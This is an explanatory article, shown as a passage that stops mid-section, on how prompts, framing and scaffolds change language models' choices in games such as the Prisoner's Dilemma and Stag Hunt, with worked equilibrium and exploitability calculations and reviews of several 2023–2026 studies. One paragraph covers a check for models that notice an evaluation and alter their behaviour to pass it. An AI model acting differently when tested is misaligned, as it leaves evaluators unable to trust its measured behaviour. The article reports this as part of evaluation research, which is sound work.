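# Eliciting strategic reasoning from language models with prompts and scaffolds, and how reliable the results are

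## What strategic reasoning is and how a prompt can draw it out

Strategic reasoning is working out what others are likely to do and choosing the best action in response. Game theory is the formal study of it, and a "game" is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose, such as an auction, a price war or a hand of poker. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face such situations when people have them negotiate, bid or play. A model's answer depends partly on its prompt, the text it receives. Elicitation is any method of getting better or different behaviour from a trained model, including prompts, worked examples, tools, programs built around the model, and further training.

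Three prompts can present the same decision to a model in different ways. The simplest gives the model a payoff table and asks it to choose A or B. The first number in each cell is the model's own payoff, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **You play B** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

Another prompt tells a story in which the model runs one of the two firms that make a certain memory chip, and asks how many chips it will produce. Each firm must choose between three million and four million without knowing the other's decision. The more chips reach the market, the lower the price. If both firms produce three million, each earns $18 million; if both produce four million, each earns $16 million. If only one produces three million, it earns $15 million and its rival earns $20 million.

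The last prompt repeats the table and adds a list of steps. The model must write down its possible actions and its payoff for each one against each action of the other player. It must then predict what the other player will do, compare its own payoffs given that prediction, and state its choice.

All three prompts use the same numbers, which come from an example in Turocy and von Stengel's *Game Theory* (2003). In each, the best answer for a player who cares only about its own payoff is B, or four million chips, because 20 is more than 18 and 16 is more than 15. But the prompts require different amounts of work from the model, and the story has associations that the table lacks, such as competition, price-fixing and what a sensible manager would do.

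### Four jobs

To reach B by strategic reasoning, the model has to do four things. First, it has to read the rules and payoffs, which for the table means seeing that "20, 15" belongs to the row for B and that the 20 is its own payoff. Second, it has to form a belief about the other player. Third, it has to find the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Fourth, it has to make the move that the best response implies, which is often not trivial. In an experiment, a test harness (the code that sends prompts, reads answers, fills in moves and computes scores) must turn the model's text into a move, and it may fail to do so with a reply like "I lean towards B, though A would be fairer".

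*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic decision-making much more finely, into 64 abilities. Several match the jobs above, including picking out the right payoff once both actions are known, tracking what another agent believes, and computing a best response. The paper also maps which abilities depend on which others. When a model does well on an advanced task but fails the simpler ones beneath it, Raman and colleagues take this as a warning that the model might fail the advanced task if it were described differently. This is the practical reason for keeping the jobs separate, since a correct move can follow from a wrong belief or from no belief at all.

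### Two standard games

The table in the example is a payoff matrix, which gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. B is a dominant strategy, meaning it gives a player a higher reward than any alternative, whatever the other player does. The game is symmetric, so B is dominant for the other player too. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore get 16 apiece, although both could have had 18.

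This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a better deal for testifying against the other, whatever the other does. Game theorists call the two actions "cooperate" (stay silent, make fewer chips) and "defect" (testify, make more). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the simplest form of the game by the order of four payoffs. The temptation to defect alone (20 for the chip makers) must exceed the reward for joint cooperation (18), which must exceed the punishment for joint defection (16), which must exceed the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (15).

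Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. If the rival makes four million chips, a firm that switches to three million lowers its profit from 16 to 15. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either firm can raise its profit from 18 to 20 by switching, even though both firms earn more there than at mutual defection.

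A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not need a belief about the other player, because the dominant strategy is best against everything. The game is thus a weak test of whether a model thinks about its opponent. The Stag Hunt is a better one. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

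| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominant. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, although each hunter prefers the first. The best action depends on what a hunter believes the partner will do. If the hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability x, hunting stag yields 4x on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so stag is better only when x is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from stag and should hunt hare. We therefore can't call hare a mistake without knowing what the player believed.

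### A zero-sum game worked in full

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so each cell of the payoff matrix needs only one number. In the matrix below, that number is the row player's payoff. The game has no name or story, and Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that a model did much worse on anonymous matrices like this one than on famous games.

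| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | -1 |
| **Bottom** | -2 | 1 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable here. If the row player chooses Top, the column player prefers Right. The row player then prefers Bottom, which makes the column player prefer Left, which makes the row player prefer Top again. The players can randomise instead. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions with set probabilities, and John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

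Let the row player choose Top with probability p. The row player's average payoff is then

- against Left: 3p - 2(1 - p) = 5p - 2
- against Right: -p + (1 - p) = 1 - 2p

The column player will pick the smaller of 5p - 2 and 1 - 2p. As p rises, the first goes up and the second goes down, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 3/7. Both expressions then equal 1/7.

We can find the column player's mix the same way. If q is the probability of Left, Top earns the row player 3q - (1 - q) = 4q - 1 and Bottom earns -2q + (1 - q) = 1 - 3q. These are equal at q = 2/7, where both are again 1/7. In equilibrium, therefore, the row player plays Top with probability 3/7 and the column player plays Left with probability 2/7. The value of the game, the average amount the row player wins, is 1/7.

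In a mixed equilibrium, each player's mix makes the other indifferent between two actions. Turocy and von Stengel explain that an indifferent player still randomises because settling on one action would give the opponent a single best reply, against which that action would no longer be best. One move is almost no evidence of whether a model has found a mixed equilibrium, since the equilibrium includes both Top and Bottom. A tester has to ask for the probabilities or have the model play many times.

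Suppose that a model, asked for the probabilities, answers 50/50 for both sides. How wrong is that? Exploitability measures it as the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. With A for the matrix, p for the row player's list of probabilities and q for the column player's, the formula in Nie and colleagues reduces to

exploitability = max(Aq) - min(pA)

Aq lists what each row earns against the column player's mix. Against 50/50, Top earns (3 - 1)/2 = 1 and Bottom earns (-2 + 1)/2 = -0.5, so the maximum is 1. pA lists what the row player's mix earns against each column. A 50/50 mix earns (3 - 2)/2 = 0.5 against Left and (-1 + 1)/2 = 0 against Right, so the minimum is 0. The exploitability is 1 - 0 = 1, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching. When both play 50/50, the row player earns 0.25, so the row player could gain 0.75 by switching to Top, and the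 column player could lose 0.25 less by switching to Right.

A gap of 1 matters more when payoffs are small, so Nie and colleagues divide the gap by twice the payoff range. Neither player can gain more than the full range by switching, so the result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only at a Nash equilibrium. Payoffs here run from -2 to 3, a range of 5, so a gap of 1 gives a normalised exploitability of 1/10 = 0.10.

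However, the least exploitable strategy does not always win the most. The equilibrium mix earns the row player 1/7 against any opponent. Against an opponent known to play 50/50, Top earns 1, but it loses 1 per round if the opponent notices and switches to Right. A model that exploits a weak opponent will therefore score lower on a test of closeness to equilibrium and higher on a test of winnings.

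### Limited depth and noisy choice

Equilibrium is a demanding standard, and game theorists have looser models for players who fall short of it. One of these, level-k reasoning, classifies players by how deeply they reason about others. A level-0 player does not reason about others and is often assumed to pick at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the matrix above, a level-1 row player faces a column player who picks at random, and chooses Top. A level-1 column player chooses Right, so a level-2 row player chooses Bottom. The row player still chooses Bottom at level 3, returns to Top at levels 4 and 5, and keeps cycling at higher levels. A single choice of Top could therefore come from a shallow reasoner or a fairly deep one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, level-k reasoning is no use for measuring depth, because every level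 from 1 upwards defects.

Logit quantal response describes players who lean towards better actions without always taking the best one. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where λ (lambda) sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a best response. For the row player facing a 50/50 opponent, Top and Bottom are worth 1 and -0.5. With λ = 1 the player picks Top about 82% of the time, and with λ = 3 about 99%. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used this idea to define an equilibrium in which every player chooses noisily and correctly allows for the others' noise. A fitted λ is an imperfect measure of rationality. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, warn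 against comparing it across games with different payoff scales, because multiplying every payoff by ten cuts the λ that fits the same choices to a tenth. They add that λ is hard to separate from the effect of the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is.

### Framing, algorithmic framing and scaffolds

Framing is the wording and story used to present a decision whose actions and payoffs stay the same. The chip makers and the bare table are two framings of one game. Turocy and von Stengel tell two stories about one payoff table of the Stag Hunt type. In the first, an internet provider chooses high or low quality while a customer decides whether to buy. In the second, two firms choose high- or low-bandwidth equipment for a shared connection. Turocy and von Stengel remark that the poorer equilibrium does not look quite so bad in the second story, even though the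 payoffs are the same.

A new story is only a change of framing if the game stays the same, and it is easy to change the game by accident. If the story adds that the chip makers will face each other again next quarter, the game becomes a repeated one, in which holding back today may be sound because the rival can reward or punish today's choice later. A story can also suggest payoffs that are not in the table, such as a fine for collusion or a partner's goodwill. In theory, the payoffs in the table already include everything the player cares about, but a model reading the story may not treat them that way.

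Algorithmic framing presents the decision as a computation with named steps, such as listing actions, predicting replies and comparing values. The third chip prompt does this with its list of steps. The game is unchanged, but the prompt now supplies a method, so the model doesn't have to come up with the idea of considering the other player. It still carries out every step itself and can misread a cell or predict badly.

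A scaffold is a program around the model that splits the task, calls the model repeatedly, keeps memory or connects it to tools. For the chip decision, a scaffold might call the model once to extract the payoffs from the story and again to estimate how likely the rival is to produce four million, then compute the best response in ordinary code. The final move would be correct whenever the extracted payoffs were, but it wouldn't show whether the model can find a best response, because the code would do that step.

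### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when well elicited, and its propensity is what it tends to do under stated, ordinary conditions. Suppose a model answers "three million" in most runs of the chip story and B in every run with the list of steps. It has the capability to find the dominant strategy, at least when given the method, and its propensity under the plain story is to cooperate. The two results do not conflict, and the cooperation alone does not show that the model failed to reason. It may have missed the dominant strategy, or it may have found it and also given weight to the rival's profit.

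A single success shows that a model can do a task if luck and outside help cannot explain it. A failure is weaker evidence about capability because it may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt, so some evaluators use prompts that encourage strategic thinking. Propensity, or how the model tends to behave, depends on the conditions, and one best result cannot establish it. A company that wants to know how its pricing assistant will behave has to test it under the prompt it will run with.

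## Changing the story while keeping the payoffs

To test for a framing effect, a researcher describes the same game in two or more ways, keeping the actions and payoffs fixed, and counts how often the model picks each action. Suppose a model chooses to make three million chips in 70% of runs with the chip story, but chooses the same action, labeled A, in only 10% of runs with the bare table. The framing effect is then 60 percentage points. The comparison works only if nothing else differs between the runs. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes four controls for this: turning off the model's memory, limiting each trial to one request and one reply, checking that the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) is empty, and opening a new session every time.

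The method comes from psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1981 that people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. In their best-known problem, people respond to a disease outbreak by choosing either a programme with a certain result or a gamble with the same average result. Most take the certain result when the options are stated as lives saved, but most take the gamble when they are stated as deaths. In 2004, Liberman and colleagues applied the idea to games. People who played a Prisoner's Dilemma called the "Community Game" cooperated more than those who played it as the "Wall Street Game".

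A name could have this effect by changing what players care about or what they expect of each other. A player who cares only about money would defect whatever they expected the other player to do, but many people would cooperate if they were confident that the other player would too, and a friendly name gives them evidence of that. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) cites a study that fits the second explanation. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) found that framing changed choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no move to predict.

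### Settings and relationships

In an early version of this experiment on language models, Lorè and Heydari (2023, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games built from the same four payoffs. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

| Game | Both cooperate | You defect alone | You cooperate alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
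| Snowdrift, or Chicken | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In Snowdrift the best choice is the opposite of the other player's, and in the Prisoner's Delight cooperating is always better. Lorè and Heydari placed each of the four games in five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, a conference on a joint environmental commitment, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends looking for a compromise. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model and asked for a choice without an explanation.

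They compared the influence of settings and games using dominance analysis, which measures how much worse a statistical model predicts the choices when it lacks one factor. Only GPT-3.5 followed the setting more than the payoffs. All five settings outranked all four games as predictors of its choices, and it mostly defected, even in the Prisoner's Delight. GPT-4 followed the payoffs more. It usually cooperated in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight and usually defected in the other two games, as if it checked only whether mutual cooperation had a higher payoff than defecting alone. In the chat between friends, however, it cooperated almost regardless of the game. LLaMa-2 also followed the payoffs more than the settings on average, though by a smaller margin, and in three of the five settings it treated all four games differently.

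The ranking can mislead, though. The chat between friends was the strongest influence on GPT-3.5, with a score of 0.016, but the same setting scored 0.161 for GPT-4, about ten times as much. The ranking makes GPT-3.5 look like the model that followed the story largely because the payoffs barely affected its choices.

Five settings cover few of the situations a model might face, and stating payoffs in points makes it obvious that the task is a game. Robinson and Burden therefore had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 short stories for every combination of ten topics, three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral) and two kinds of world (real or imaginary). All 6,000 stories were meant to be one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and described the payoffs only in words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same Llama model, all from 2024, then chose an action for one of the characters.

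GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of stories, with neutral parties in 61% and with enemies in 44%. For Llama the topic mattered more: it cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century world politics and in 26% of stories about sport. Whether a story was set in the real world or an imaginary one had large effects on GPT-4o, but they ran in opposite directions for different stories, so it cooperated in 59% of both kinds overall. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated in 98% of the real-world versions and 37% of the imaginary ones.

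These shifts are fairly regular. Robinson and Burden could predict 70 to 74% of a model's choices from the topic, the relationship, the kind of world and the order of the options. The models often named the Prisoner's Dilemma in their explanations, but their choices varied just as much when they did. A tester who writes only a handful of stories could therefore report a very high or very low cooperation rate for the same model, depending on the stories.

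### Taking the story away

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, compared how newer models play games presented as stories and as bare numbers. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks from AI, and had GPT-5.1 match suitable risks to six standard games and write a story for each match. Filtering left 1,535 scenarios, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same decision.

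The stories describe outcomes in words, without numbers or game-theory terms. A program confirmed that the numerical payoffs behind 1,530 of the scenarios are in the right order for their game, but it did not check the prose. To check the prose, Cobben and colleagues relied on ratings by GPT-5.1 and on two people who read 30 stories and agreed on which game 26 of them described.

Each of 15 models chose separately for each of the two players, and Cobben and colleagues scored the pair of choices. Utilitarian accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the pair gives the highest total payoff, and Nash accuracy is the share in which the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation counts towards utilitarian accuracy and mutual defection towards Nash accuracy. With the stories alone, average utilitarian accuracy was 61% across all six games and 47% in the Prisoner's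 Dilemma.

Cobben and colleagues then added the payoff numbers to the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, Nash accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points on average and utilitarian accuracy fell by 10.6. They suggest that visible payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models lost 15 to 30 points of utilitarian accuracy, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

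Removing the story altogether had a much larger effect. Mean Nash accuracy was 0.912 when the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas consisted only of payoffs and two actions called A and B, compared with about 0.3 when they were presented as stories. The table shows how accuracy changed for seven of the models.

| Model | Both cooperate, story | Both defect, story | Both defect, bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
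| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 1% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 5% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% | 100% |

Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated more than any other model when the games were told as stories, but it defected every time when they were presented only as payoff tables. A tester who used only the tables would have found no difference between it and Grok 4.1 Fast.

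However, high Nash accuracy is not always a sign of reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the test, also reached 100% on the bare Prisoner's Dilemmas. In No Conflict, a game where one action is best for both players whatever the other does, its accuracy fell from 100% with stories to zero with bare payoffs. A model that picked the same letter every time would produce both of these bare-payoff scores.

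Giving the models only the payoffs, without a story, also did not bring them closer to equilibrium in general. Average Nash accuracy rose in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in simple coordination games, but fell in the other four. The largest drop, 24 points, was in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to choose the same option but each has a different favourite, so they fail to match if both insist on their own.

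Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions that change the game itself, so their effects are not framing effects. In text added to the story, the other party announces its intentions, signs a binding contract or offers a payment, both parties face penalties, or a mediator recommends an action. A payment alters the payoffs, for example, and a binding contract leaves the other party only one action. The mediator raised utilitarian accuracy the most, by 31 points, but it recommends the socially best action, so part of that gain may come from models taking advice. In Chicken, whose usual story has two drivers speeding towards each other, announcements raised crashes from 6% of games to 26%, and contracts raised them to 38%, because each side learned that the other would swerve, which made driving straight the best response.

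A model might also choose differently because it notices that it is being tested. To check for this, Cobben and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read 2,666 records of reasoning from ten of the models and look for signs that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass. It flagged nine records, or 0.34%, which makes open gaming of the test unlikely. But a model could react to a test without writing anything about it, and for five of the ten models Claude Sonnet 5 could read only summaries of the reasoning.

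### Names, letters and order

A tester can also keep the setting and change only the names of the actions. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) does this with the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard version, both prisoners serve one year if they cooperate and three years if they defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. The flipped version swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect", so two prisoners who "defect" serve one year each. A model that reads the rules and aims for a good result for both prisoners should therefore change its answer from "cooperate" to "defect".

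Ong tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, two models from 2024, on three wordings of the same game. The first prompt names the game as an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The second drops the name but keeps the prisoners and the two action words. The third is neutral, with players who lose dollars and choose between X and Y. The table shows the share of runs in which each model chose "defect" or Y when told to think step by step.

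| Wording | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, flipped | Mistral-Nemo, standard | Mistral-Nemo, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name dropped | 0% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Neutral | 5% | 100% | 11% | 75% |

The choices alone do not prove a mistake, because "cooperate" is the better action for a selfish player in a single round of the flipped game. It leads to zero or three years in prison, while "defect" leads to one or five. The models' explanations are stronger evidence of a mistake. When the prompt named the game, both models cited tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that opens by cooperating, without adjusting it to the new rules. When the prompt left out the name, GPT-4o got part of the flipped rules right but still wrote that a lone defector goes free, so it had misread the payoffs before any reasoning about the other player.

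The experiment has only 20 runs per condition, and the neutral prompt changes the names, the prisoners and the currency together, so we can't tell which change helped. Ong also suggests that step-by-step reasoning may make models rely more on their presumptions, because when the name was missing, GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70% of runs without reasoning and 35% with it, a difference of seven runs. In the neutral version, however, GPT-4o switched to Y more often with reasoning (every run) than without it (70%).

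Option letters carry even less meaning than names, but swapping them also changed some decisions. Robinson and Burden gave the models each story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B. The decision changed in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and in 21% for GPT-4o. Some of this is probably chance, since the models sample their answers at random. When Cobben and colleagues ran the same prompts five times, 92% of the results matched the most common result for that scenario, which implies that any two runs disagreed about 15% of the time. The comparison is loose because the models and scenarios differed. But chance would raise cooperation as often as it lowered it, and in Robinson and Burden's data, cooperation usually fell when it was the second option. For GPT-4o, it fell by more than 30 points in five of the 60 combinations of topic, relationship and world.

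The order of the options mattered in GT-HarmBench too. In its 180 coordination scenarios, two players must pick the same option without communicating, and neither option is better. Random choice would succeed half the time. With the payoffs shown, the models succeeded about 85% of the time, but when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, success fell by 10.5 points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 3 to 6 points, while Qwen3 30B lost 21.

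Cobben and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely partly on position instead of meaning. However, choosing the first option can be good strategy in a coordination game. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. In one answer from the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose "Alpha" over "Beta" because it came first and the other side would probably reason the same way. This works if both sides see the same order, and shuffling removes that cue. The 10.5 points therefore measure how much the models used the order, whether or not they had a good reason to.

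Details like these can also mislead the tester. In a bluffing game discussed under "Test faults that look like strategic behaviour", an audit reversed the framing result.

### Gains and losses

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) returns to risk, the original subject of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people gamble more when facing a loss than a gain. The paper's gambles have no second player to predict, so they are evidence about framing more than about strategic reasoning. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, chose between a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all worth 0.5 points on average. One version of each scenario stressed an opportunity and the other a threat.

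Payne scored the safe option as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2, and subtracted the average in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive number fits prospect theory. These are the averages over the five models:

| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 |
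| Business merger | -0.03 |
| Trade route dispute | -0.04 |
| Career change | -0.51 |

Payne's abstract states that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The figures don't support that. The largest effect by far comes from the sport scenario, and the next largest comes from the career change, where it goes against what prospect theory predicts. The effects in the two military crises do go in the same direction for all five models, at least in English.

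The sporting result is also hard to interpret, because the two versions offer the same points but describe different situations. In the gain version the game is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A sensible coach would take more risks when 15 points down, because a small certain benefit isn't enough to catch up.

To test whether the wording caused the framing effects, Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation. Both models said all the options were equal every time, and Payne concludes that the effects come from the language. But o3's answers show that the notation also defined value as the number of points gained, in effect telling the models to be risk-neutral. The prose scenarios didn't include this definition. Because the control both removed the story and added a goal, either change could explain the result.

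### Is responding to the story a mistake?

Lorè and Heydari write that, in game theory, context should not matter as long as the incentives stay the same. By that standard, a model that cooperates with a friend but defects against a chief executive for the same payoffs has made an error in at least one of the two cases. Cobben and colleagues instead treat defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as the failure, so the same cooperative choice can count as irrational in one study and as a success in the other.

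But a story can easily add something that the stated payoffs leave out. GPT-4's explanations suggest that Lorè and Heydari's settings came with different goals. GPT-4 mentioned maximising profit for the chief executives, and wrote that the ultimate goal for the friends was to benefit the friendship. If the prompt set those goals, GPT-4 was right to weigh the points differently. Its argument that the friendship would matter beyond the interaction was weaker, because the prompt described a one-time event and gave the payoffs in full.

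A story can also add ethical considerations that the payoffs leave out. In one GT-HarmBench scenario, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial can either explain the risks properly or pressure patients into signing up. The payoffs cover the psychiatrists' grants and reputations but include nothing for the patients. A model that insists on proper consent may have understood the dilemma and also given weight to the patients. It could defect in the bare version without being inconsistent, because that version has no patients.

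Some evidence suggests that the models do understand the games. In a separate test, Cobben and colleagues asked the models to identify the Nash equilibrium, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87%. Yet its choices ended in mutual defection, the equilibrium, in only 9% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. Not knowing the equilibrium can't explain most of that gap. In the four models whose reasoning they analysed, arguments about collective welfare were more common when the outcome was socially best, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were more common when it was not. A model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its choice, but this pattern is consistent with the stories having changed what the models gave weight to.

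Unstated consequences can affect a model's choice even when it does the arithmetic correctly. In one of Payne's military scenarios, o3 calculated that all three options had the same expected value, then chose the middle one because negotiating would reward an incursion and escalating might widen the conflict. The prompt assigned no points to either consequence, but anyone advising a real government would consider both. People also read more into a problem than its author intended. Payne cites work by Mandel in which the framing effect in the disease problem largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for how people interpreted the numbers.

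Robinson and Burden tried to limit such additions by telling the models to consider only the given context and no future effects. This instruction addresses concerns about reputation in later encounters but not ethical concerns, and their stories may not preserve the payoffs. In their sample story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose strict or flexible loan terms. If both choose strict terms, both have moderate success. If only one switches to flexible terms, it gains a short-term boost to its reputation or influence. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that boost has to be worth more than the moderate success. A reader could reasonably think it isn't, and for that reader cooperating is the better choice.

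Designs that change nothing a player could care about come closest to showing an error. Swapping the letters A and B gives a model no reason to change its choice, so any shift beyond the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt is a fault. Ong's flipped rules give nearly as clear evidence, at least where GPT-4o misstates the prison terms, because misreading the rules is wrong whatever the player's goals or moral views. The comparisons between friends and executives, allies and enemies, or stories and bare tables are weaker evidence, because a model that chooses differently may be responding reasonably to the change.

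A researcher could make a story test stricter by giving the model a goal, such as earning the most points for itself, and stating that the points cover every consequence and that the players will never meet again. The researcher should also have the model repeat the payoffs before it chooses, to identify misreadings separately. If the model's choice still changed with the setting, it would be failing to follow the stated goal. But the stricter prompt would no longer show what the model does when a user simply describes a situation and asks for advice, so the looser stories are better for testing that.

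## Telling the model to play strategically

A tester can also keep the situation the same and change the model's instructions. The usual additions are a goal, a role, a request to think step by step, and a request to predict the other player's move before choosing. Each can raise a score for a different reason, so a higher score doesn't show what the model was missing.

### A stated goal

A goal specifies which outcomes the model should prefer. In the chip example, the right answer is four million chips if the goal is to "maximise your own firm's profit" and three million if it is to "maximise the two firms' combined profit". A model told to maximise only its own payoff makes a mistake if it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played once.

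In a repeated game, the goal of maximising one's own payoff can be consistent with either cooperating or defecting. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, told four open models from 2024 to maximise their own cumulative payoff "over many rounds". Each then played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. When they had to answer with a single word, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos score as the greatest possible distance from equilibrium. But the goal didn't rule this out. Each player earned 3 points per round, whereas mutual defection would have earned them 1, and the prompt didn't say which round would be the last. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, point out that a rational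 player defects throughout when the number of rounds is known, but that partly cooperative strategies can be advantageous when it isn't.

Akata and colleagues also gave GPT-4 explicit goals in a ten-round game in which its partner defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again, with or without the goals. Defecting against this partner earned 10 points per round and cooperating earned 8, so a goal of scoring points would have given GPT-4 no reason to cooperate.

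A cleaner test needs a game in which nobody could want the worse result. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had models play 100 rounds against a partner that always makes the same move, such as Rock in Rock, Paper, Scissors. They measured regret, the average number of points per round that a model loses compared with the best possible play. These are some of their results for Llama-3 70B, where lower is better:

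| Prompt | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Think step by step | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| Predict the partner's move first | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Partner's actual move given | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Partner's move given, maximising stressed | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Simple learning program, no language model | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

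Stressing the goal of maximising reward helped in all three games. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it may have worked by directing the model's attention to the payoffs. It is unlikely to have changed the model's preferences, since losing to Rock benefits only the opponent.

### Thinking step by step

A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece can draw on the text before it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, therefore lets it write down the payoffs, compare them and use the result. It doesn't specify the steps, unlike the prompts under "Writing a reasoning procedure into the prompt".

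In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 13 games, 30 times per game. The games included zero-sum games, Stag Hunts and Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, and games with a first mover or hidden information. They fitted a statistical model meant to separate a language model's depth of reasoning from the influence of the game, instead of only counting equilibrium choices.

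The fitted model combines level-k reasoning with logit quantal response. It treats the 30 runs as a population of players at different levels:

- The share of players at level k is e^(-τ) τ^k / k!, where τ (tau) is the average level. With τ = 1, 37% of players are at level 0 and another 37% at level 1. With τ = 4, fewer than 2% are at level 0.
- A player at level k expects opponents from the levels below and chooses with precision λ = γ × k. Level 0 therefore picks at random, and higher levels respond more sharply to payoffs.
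- For each game, Jia and colleagues look for the values of τ and γ (gamma) that make the observed choices most likely. They read τ as reasoning and γ as the effect of context.

This separation is weak in symmetric games with two actions. The fitted model predicts only one number for such a game, the share of players choosing a given action, and many pairs of τ and γ predict the same share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, τ = 0.92 with a very large γ and τ = 3 with a smaller γ fit a defection rate of 80% equally well.

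The fitted model also assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it can never predict cooperation above 50%, so its closest match for a language model that usually cooperates is a player choosing at random. OpenAI's o1 had the highest τ of all 22 models in the standard zero-sum game (4.741) and the lowest in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma (0.143). The low value may be due to o1 cooperating, although the prompt told it to maximise its own number, and is unlikely to be due to weaker reasoning in that game.

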